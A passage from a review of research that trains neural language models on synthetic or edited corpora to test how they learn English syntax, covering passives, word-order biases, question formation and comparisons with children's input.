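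The researchers trained networks with the GPT-2 Small design on 100 million words of web text. For each verb, they measured how much less probable a passive sentence was than its active counterpart. The differences between verbs closely matched the judgements of English speakers (r = 0.9).

To test entrenchment, they removed passive sentences containing ordinary verbs. *Drop* had 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences. They kept 3,253 active and 18 passive ones to match the ratio for *last*, about 181 to 1. They did this for twelve pairs of verbs and trained five networks on each corpus. The ordinary verb's passive always became less acceptable, but it usually remained more acceptable than the passive of the verb it was matched to.

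To test affectedness, they replaced verbs such as *drop* with *last*, *cost* or *resemble* in active sentences. In one edited sentence, a pilot *lasted* a bomb into the water. For each sentence a verb gained this way, they removed one of its original active sentences, which kept its frequency constant. The passives of *cost* and *resemble* became more acceptable, but those of *last* did not do so consistently. One possible reason is that the parser found an object in only 13% of the sentences with *last*, and the edit left the others unchanged.

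Leong and Linzen inserted an invented verb into up to 2,000 active sentences and never into a passive one. The more often the verb occurred, the less acceptable its passive became, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. The passive was also slightly less acceptable when the verb's objects were strongly affected (p = .049), which is the opposite of what the affectedness hypothesis predicts. However, the two affectedness conditions used different test sentences, which could have caused such a small difference. Leong and Linzen conclude that both factors contribute, but their evidence for entrenchment is much stronger.

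### Rival explanations under each design

| Rival explanation | Does a generated corpus rule it out? | Does edited text rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data still contained direct evidence for the rule | Yes, if the grammar cannot produce such sentences | Only as far as the filter is accurate |
| The edit changed another cue | Often, because the researcher can count and balance the cues | Only for cues the researcher thinks to check |
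| The result depends on a tiny vocabulary or a few sentence patterns | No | Largely |
| The cue matters only when others are missing | No | Yes, if removing it from otherwise intact text does harm |

Even an accurate filter can miss enough sentences to affect what a model learns. Leong and Linzen searched their corpus for strings such as *was* followed by a past participle, and found that their parser had failed to label 24 out of 500 as passives. At that rate, nearly 60 passives of *drop* would have escaped deletion, more than three times the 18 they kept on purpose. These missed passives could explain part of the remaining gap between *drop* and *last*. A filter can also remove too much, as the one used by Yamaguchi and colleagues did with sentences like *the dog on the couch barks*. A researcher who writes the grammar avoids both problems by choosing which sentence types it can produce.

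The closest thing to a control language for side effects in this work is Dai and colleagues' removal of matched random sentences. It shows that accuracy did not fall merely because the corpus was smaller, but the selected sentences may still have had several useful properties in common. Wang, Chen and colleagues could isolate a single property with their control language because they had generated all the text themselves.

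With generated corpora, it is harder to rule out that a network has learned something peculiar to the grammar. Wikipedia sentences vary too much for a network to learn agreement from fixed word positions, as Hobbs and McCoy's networks could have done. Changing one cue in real text also leaves the others in place, but word order, meaning and the remaining vocabulary did not make up for the 12 points that networks lost without function words.

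If changing a cue does not harm the network's performance, the cue may still be useful, because the network may have learned the same rule from something else in the text, as Patil and colleagues' networks evidently did. A generated corpus without those alternatives could show that the cue is sufficient by itself.

Leong and Linzen's invented verb combines parts of both designs. The researchers knew exactly how often the verb occurred and that it never appeared in the passive, while the network learned the rest of English from ordinary text. But they needed thousands of suitable sentences to put it in and used the language model GPT-4o to write them, so these sentences may differ from human writing in ways that nobody has measured.

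## How far the results carry over to natural language

A result from a synthetic grammar applies to English only if the grammar isolated the intended cue, the test measured whether the network learned the rule, and the effect persists alongside the other regularities of real speech and text. Applying the result to children requires further assumptions about what they hear and how they learn.

### Does the grammar contain only the intended cue?

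To find out whether networks learn some word orders more easily than others, White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, built an unusually well controlled set of languages. Comparing English with Japanese would not have answered the question, because the two differ in much more than word order. Edited English was not ideal either, since Ravfogel and colleagues had moved subjects, verbs and objects but left the order inside each phrase English. White and Cotterell instead wrote one probabilistic grammar with invented words and six switches:

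| Switch | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | before the verb phrase | after it |
| Object | before the verb | after it |
| Clause marker, like *that* in *I think that the cat eats* | at the end of its clause | at the start |
| Prepositional phrase | before the noun, with the preposition last | after the noun, with the preposition first |
| Adjective | before the noun | after it |
| Relative clause | before the noun | after it |

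The six on/off switches give 64 languages. English roughly corresponds to off, on, on, on, off, on, and Japanese has every switch off. A program generated 100,000 sentences and wrote each one in all 64 orders. For every language, the researchers trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers on 8,000 sentences each and measured their perplexity on new sentences.

Perplexity is a fair measure here, although it would have been misleading for Yang and colleagues' edited Wikipedia texts. The 64 versions of a sentence have the same words and result from the same choices in the grammar, so they have the same probability unless a change of order makes two different sentences identical. The lowest attainable perplexity is therefore practically the same in every language.

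The LSTMs did about equally well on all 64 languages, while the transformers' results varied considerably. This variation did not match how common each word order is among the world's languages. Transformers did about as well with object-verb-subject order, which is very rare, as with subject-object-verb order, which is the most common.

The design rules out differences in content between the languages, but a preference could still depend on something they all share. For example, Hopkins (2022) points out in *Towards More Natural Artificial Languages* that the grammar chooses nouns, verbs and adjectives independently. Like the six-rule grammar, in which cats bark as often as dogs, it therefore lacks the selectional preferences of real verbs, which tend to occur with particular subjects and objects.

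In Hopkins's alternative, every verb develops its own favourites. Each time the program needs an object for a verb, it either repeats one of that verb's earlier objects, favouring the most frequent, or makes a fresh draw from the general distribution of objects. If it has already chosen n objects for the verb, k of them by fresh draws, the probability of another fresh draw is:

(θ + d · k) / (θ + n)

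The settings θ and d control variety. With d = 0.4, n = 100 and k = 10, the probability is about 4% if θ = 0.1 and about 13% if θ = 10, so a low θ produces verbs with a few dominant objects.

Hopkins chose the settings so that generated word pairs repeated about as often as pairs in one English corpus, then checked the result against a second English corpus. At various corpus sizes, he measured the share of pairs that occurred exactly once. For verb-object pairs, this share differed from the second corpus's by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.088 when a program chose the words independently.

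Hopkins then trained networks on an English-like and a Japanese-like word order. Transformers did better with the Japanese-like order. LSTMs did significantly better with the English-like one, as Ravfogel and colleagues' results would suggest. In White and Cotterell's experiment, LSTMs had shown no clear preference. The more natural word pairings may have caused this change, but Hopkins also trained his networks on ten times as many sentences, and he doesn't report training any on independently chosen words under the same conditions.

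Hobbs and McCoy varied selectional preference as a cue to agreement. A grammar that chooses words independently removes this cue, so a network that fails to learn agreement from such a grammar might still have succeeded with natural word pairings.

Newer synthetic languages correct some of these problems but not others. In *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, Tosolini and Blevins (2025) used 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, compared with Hobbs and McCoy's 40 stems of each. They gave the word frequencies a Zipf exponent of 1.2, based on a corpus of American English. Their languages still have no semantics, so words don't co-occur as they do in natural language, even though their frequencies are realistic.

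Artificial languages used in experiments on people often have a similar gap. Natural languages link a verb's meaning to the sentence structures it allows, but Conwell and Snedeker (2024) observe in *Semantic Cues Facilitate Structural Generalizations in Artificial Language Learning* that experimenters typically pair meanings and structures at random.

### Does the test measure the rule?

A minimal pair compares two probabilities, and structure is only one of the things that affect them. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, work out when such a comparison is informative. In *the old man the walls*, the words *the walls* make sense only if *man* is a verb. Call this analysis X, the preceding words C and the following words w. If w is practically impossible under any other analysis, then:

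P(w | C) ≈ P(w | X, C) · P(X | C)

The first factor is the probability of *the walls* given the right analysis, and the second is the probability the network gives that analysis. Replacing *man* with *manned* raises the second factor and hardly affects the first. Suppose the first factor is 0.05 in both sentences, while the second is 0.02 after *the old man* and 0.8 after *the old manned*. *The walls* is then 40 times as probable in the second sentence, entirely because the network gives the right analysis a higher probability.

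The comparison is hard to interpret if anything other than the structure changes. In the questions that Kam and colleagues studied, *is* was far more probable than *crying* after *who*, regardless of how the network analysed the rest of the sentence.

*Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) describes a further problem with agreement tests. It distinguishes syntactic structure from its coding properties, the visible devices that signal the structure, such as word order and endings. *The dog chased the cat* has much the same structure in English and Finnish, but English identifies the subject mainly by position and Finnish by a case ending. Agreement is another such device, so a network that gets a verb form wrong may have identified the right subject but not detected that it is plural. Kulmizev and Nivre also warn that averaging scores over many kinds of test sentence treats syntax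 as a single ability and hides such differences.

A model can also score high by memorizing. To separate memorization from rule learning, Tosolini and Blevins tested verbs that had occurred in training and verbs that had not. Their languages had between 1 and 64 verb classes, comparable to Spanish conjugations, each with its own endings for person and number. In one test, the wrong sentence had an ending for the wrong person or number. In the other, the ending had the right person and number but belonged to another class.

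They trained 800 networks with the GPT-2 Small architecture, half from random weights and half from a GPT-2 that had already learned English. After a million training sentences, agreement accuracy was at least 97.5% on familiar verbs, even with 64 classes. Accuracy was lower on new verbs, and the drop grew with the number of classes.

On the class test, accuracy on new verbs could only be at chance, 50%, because nothing about a new verb indicates its class. One correct example should be enough to identify the class, but networks trained from random weights stayed at chance even when given one. Networks first trained on English reached about 68% when they had little further training. Tosolini and Blevins attribute this improvement to copying, because the test repeated the exact verb form from the example about one time in six. Copying in those cases and guessing in the rest would give 1/6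 + 5/6 × 1/2, or about 58%, so copying does not fully explain the result.

On familiar verbs, networks did slightly better on the class test when a language had more classes, even far more than most natural languages have. This is probably because each ending then follows fewer verbs, which makes the combinations easier to remember. If the researchers had tested only familiar verbs, they could have mistaken the better scores for knowledge of conjugation. But entirely new verbs are a harder test than Hobbs and McCoy's, which used new combinations of familiar nouns and verbs.

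Even the way researchers score a sentence can matter. In *BabyBERTa*, Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers to fill in missing words, using five million words of speech to children, and tested them on minimal pairs for 13 grammatical phenomena. They scored sentences either all at once or by hiding one word at a time and adding up the results. One network design averaged 60.5% with the first method and 77.6% with the second.

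The difference came from a standard training procedure that sometimes requires a network to predict a word left visible in its input. When Huebner and colleagues left this step out, the averages were 77.9% and 78.0%. The best of these networks scored 80.5%, close to the 81.0% scored by RoBERTa, a much larger model trained on 30 billion words. But under the scoring method that hides one word at a time, the small networks averaged 78.0% and RoBERTa scored 90.2%.

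For the test sentences, the researchers chose words that were about equally frequent in all the training corpora they compared. They also calculated how well a predictor would do if it always chose the sentence with the more frequent words. The test still had some flaws. A later version dropped ambiguous words such as *Spanish*, which can be a noun or an adjective, and Huebner, in *BabyBERTa 2*, reports that BabyBERTa's results fell slightly.

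### Does the effect hold in richer data?

One way to make synthetic text more like natural language is to use a much larger grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema built one with 2.5 million rules. They started with 96 grammatical categories and used a program to split them into 718 narrower ones, so that the rules could capture some of the links between particular words. The generated text had the same Zipf exponent (1.12) as the original book sentences.

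The generated text matched natural word frequencies but did not preserve all the relations between words, as the lower perplexity of the network trained on the original sentences indicates. Jumelet and Zuidema do not establish which cues their grammar lost, or which differences between generated and natural text would change an experiment's conclusions. A result may therefore not carry over to natural language even when the grammar has millions of rules and reproduces natural word frequencies.

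Another approach is to train on what children hear. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues did this for question formation in *How poor is the stimulus?*, using 8.5 million words of speech to North American children. Their LSTMs and transformers predicted new text from these transcripts better than a model based on the previous four words, and they passed many general tests of grammar. The test of the question rule offered six versions of each question. For *the dog who has seen a boy did try*, they included:

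- *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?* (correct)
- *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?*
- *Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?*
- *Has the dog who seen a boy did try?* (the linear rule)

Both kinds of network most often preferred the second version, which moves the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main clause's auxiliary. It differs from the correct question only in its first word, so a network has to connect *has* with *try* across the relative clause to reject it. The correct version was the second least common choice. The correct version and the version that repeats *did*, which both put the main auxiliary first, together accounted for 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

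In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs based on real questions to children. They chose the right first word almost every time on ordinary questions. When a relative clause made the two rules give different answers, the networks followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Some of their answers fit neither rule. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same auxiliary, regardless of its position in the statement. Training the networks first to predict the rest of the transcripts helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse.

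These results seem to conflict with those of Mueller and Linzen (2023) in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*. They first trained transformers to restore missing stretches of ordinary text from several sources, then trained them further on 100,000 ambiguous examples based on McCoy and colleagues' question data. The table shows how often a network with eight encoder and eight decoder layers began a deciding question with the main clause's auxiliary.

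| Text in the first stage | Words | Correct auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |

Models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text needed about a billion words to exceed 50% accuracy, while those trained on Simple Wikipedia, which is written in easier English, needed about 100 million. Mueller and Linzen conclude that models learn hierarchical structure from less data when the language is simpler. They suggest that each word appears in more contexts when the vocabulary is small, and that short sentences make the structure clearer.

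The size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers stopped the first stage when the networks trained on children's input did best on the syntactic tasks, and used the same number of steps for Wikipedia. Another stopping point might have suited Wikipedia better. They also ran the first stage only once for each text, so they could not measure how much its random seed affected the results. Variation between seeds may explain why ten times as much Wikipedia text gave a lower score.

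The frequency of questions may matter too. Huebner and colleagues found that questions make up at least 40% of the sentences in their child-directed corpus, but at most 1% in their Wikipedia sample. Accuracy on Mueller and Linzen's other task, forming passives, was close to 100% with all the texts in the table. But question frequency cannot easily explain why models trained on Simple Wikipedia did better than those trained on ordinary Wikipedia, so simplicity probably has some effect of its own.

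The two studies of question formation also differ in method. Yedetore and colleagues trained shallower networks to predict the next word and took their question examples from real speech, whereas Mueller and Linzen took theirs from an artificial grammar. If Mueller and Linzen's dataset kept McCoy and colleagues' copying task, it also contained statements with a relative clause in the subject. Qin and colleagues found that such statements can lead transformers to learn the hierarchical rule. Speech to children may therefore prepare a network to use a cue that is too weak in the speech itself. Testing this would require training the same networks on both sets of question examples.

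Other comparisons of training text found smaller benefits, and *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* found no consistent benefit. Huebner and colleagues' networks averaged 77.2% accuracy after training on speech to children, 79.0% on news articles simplified for schoolchildren and 73.0% on Wikipedia. The networks trained on Wikipedia did especially badly on questions. Even the networks trained on speech to children were at chance on gender agreement and on words like *any*, which need a suitable context such as a negative.

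The order of the texts can also matter. Huebner and colleagues' networks scored 80.3% when trained on the speech to children before the simplified news, and 74.3% in the opposite order. Replacing the speech with Wikipedia removed the effect. Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce the benefit of starting small in generated sentences, but their result does not settle whether order matters in natural text. However, a child's input is never divided into two such blocks.

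Networks trained on artificial sequences before natural language provide more direct evidence that learning can carry over. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky first trained transformers on artificial languages with different kinds of structure. Simple regular patterns were much less useful for learning natural language than more complex ones. Recursively nested pairs of symbols, as in *a b b a*, helped considerably, but pairs that could cross, as in *a b a b*, helped more.

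This experiment shows that a network can apply something it learned from meaningless symbols to real language. It does not identify the cues from which networks learn English syntax, because the researchers supplied the structure in advance. Nor does it show that children begin with a similar preference.

### What can the results say about children?

The models' input is hard to compare with children's because estimates of children's input differ, even among three of these studies that cite the same 1995 work by Betty Hart and Todd Risley. Yedetore and colleagues estimate that children hear 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, and Huebner and colleagues no more than 10 to 50 million by about six. Wilcox and colleagues assume 11 million a year, or 66 million by six. At that rate, hearing the eight billion words and word parts in their GPT-2's training text would take about eight human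 lifetimes. The model's 85.7% accuracy on a test of centre embedding is thus weak evidence of what a child could learn in a few years.

Hobbs and McCoy's 9,600 training sentences are far fewer than a child hears, but every one of them shows agreement, while many utterances to children do not. A comparison of synthetic and natural input should therefore consider both how many useful examples a learner receives and how much other material surrounds them.

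Text also leaves out sources of help such as intonation, the visible scene and other people's responses to what a child says. But a network trained on text avoids some of a child's difficulties, such as finding the words in continuous sound and working out which of the things in a scene a speaker is talking about. The second difficulty may be why photographs helped Kuribayashi and Baldwin's networks less than simple drawings did. It is therefore unclear whether learning from text is easier or harder overall.

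Even if a network learned a rule from realistic text, that would show only that a cue in the text is sufficient for learning the rule. Hobbs and McCoy's match with CHILDES suggests at most that their cue is present in the speech children hear. Neither result would show that children use the cue.

Defenders of this research argue that a simplified model can be informative without copying a child. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics, call language models "model systems" that show how a learner can acquire and represent linguistic structure. They reject the argument that a network trained on strings can represent only strings, because people learn language from sound yet can represent more than sounds.

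This defence works best against claims that something is unlearnable without innate grammar, since a single successful network is a counterexample. A failure proves less, because another network may still succeed. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, Ahuja and colleagues' networks succeeded on the question data that McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks had failed on. Similarly, the failure of Yedetore and colleagues' networks shows that predicting children's input well does not guarantee learning the right rule, but it leaves open whether another general-purpose learner would succeed.

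A network's success in learning from a cue in a synthetic corpus is little evidence about natural language if the cue is much weaker in speech. It is uncertain whether this is the case for collocations, because the exponent measured in CHILDES may partly reflect common pronouns.

An advantage of studying networks is that researchers can change their training data, inspect their internal states and switch off parts of them. This can show why a cue helps a particular network. The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that the explanation would apply to people. He imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours.

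Futrell and Mahowald answer with Resnik's own example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which listen for echoes. They argue that dolphins doing science would still learn a lot from studying sharks, including which of their assumptions about catching prey were wrong. That is a good reason to study networks, but the example also supports the critics' main point. Knowing how a shark finds prey would give the dolphins a hypothesis about themselves that they would still have to test on dolphins.

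Comparing errors is one such test, because learners with different strategies should make different mistakes. Yedetore and colleagues' networks seldom preferred questions that repeat the main auxiliary, although children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment often produced them. This suggests that the networks were not learning questions the way children do. To test collocational bootstrapping, researchers could check whether young children make fewer agreement errors with verbs whose subjects are predictable than with equally frequent verbs whose subjects vary.
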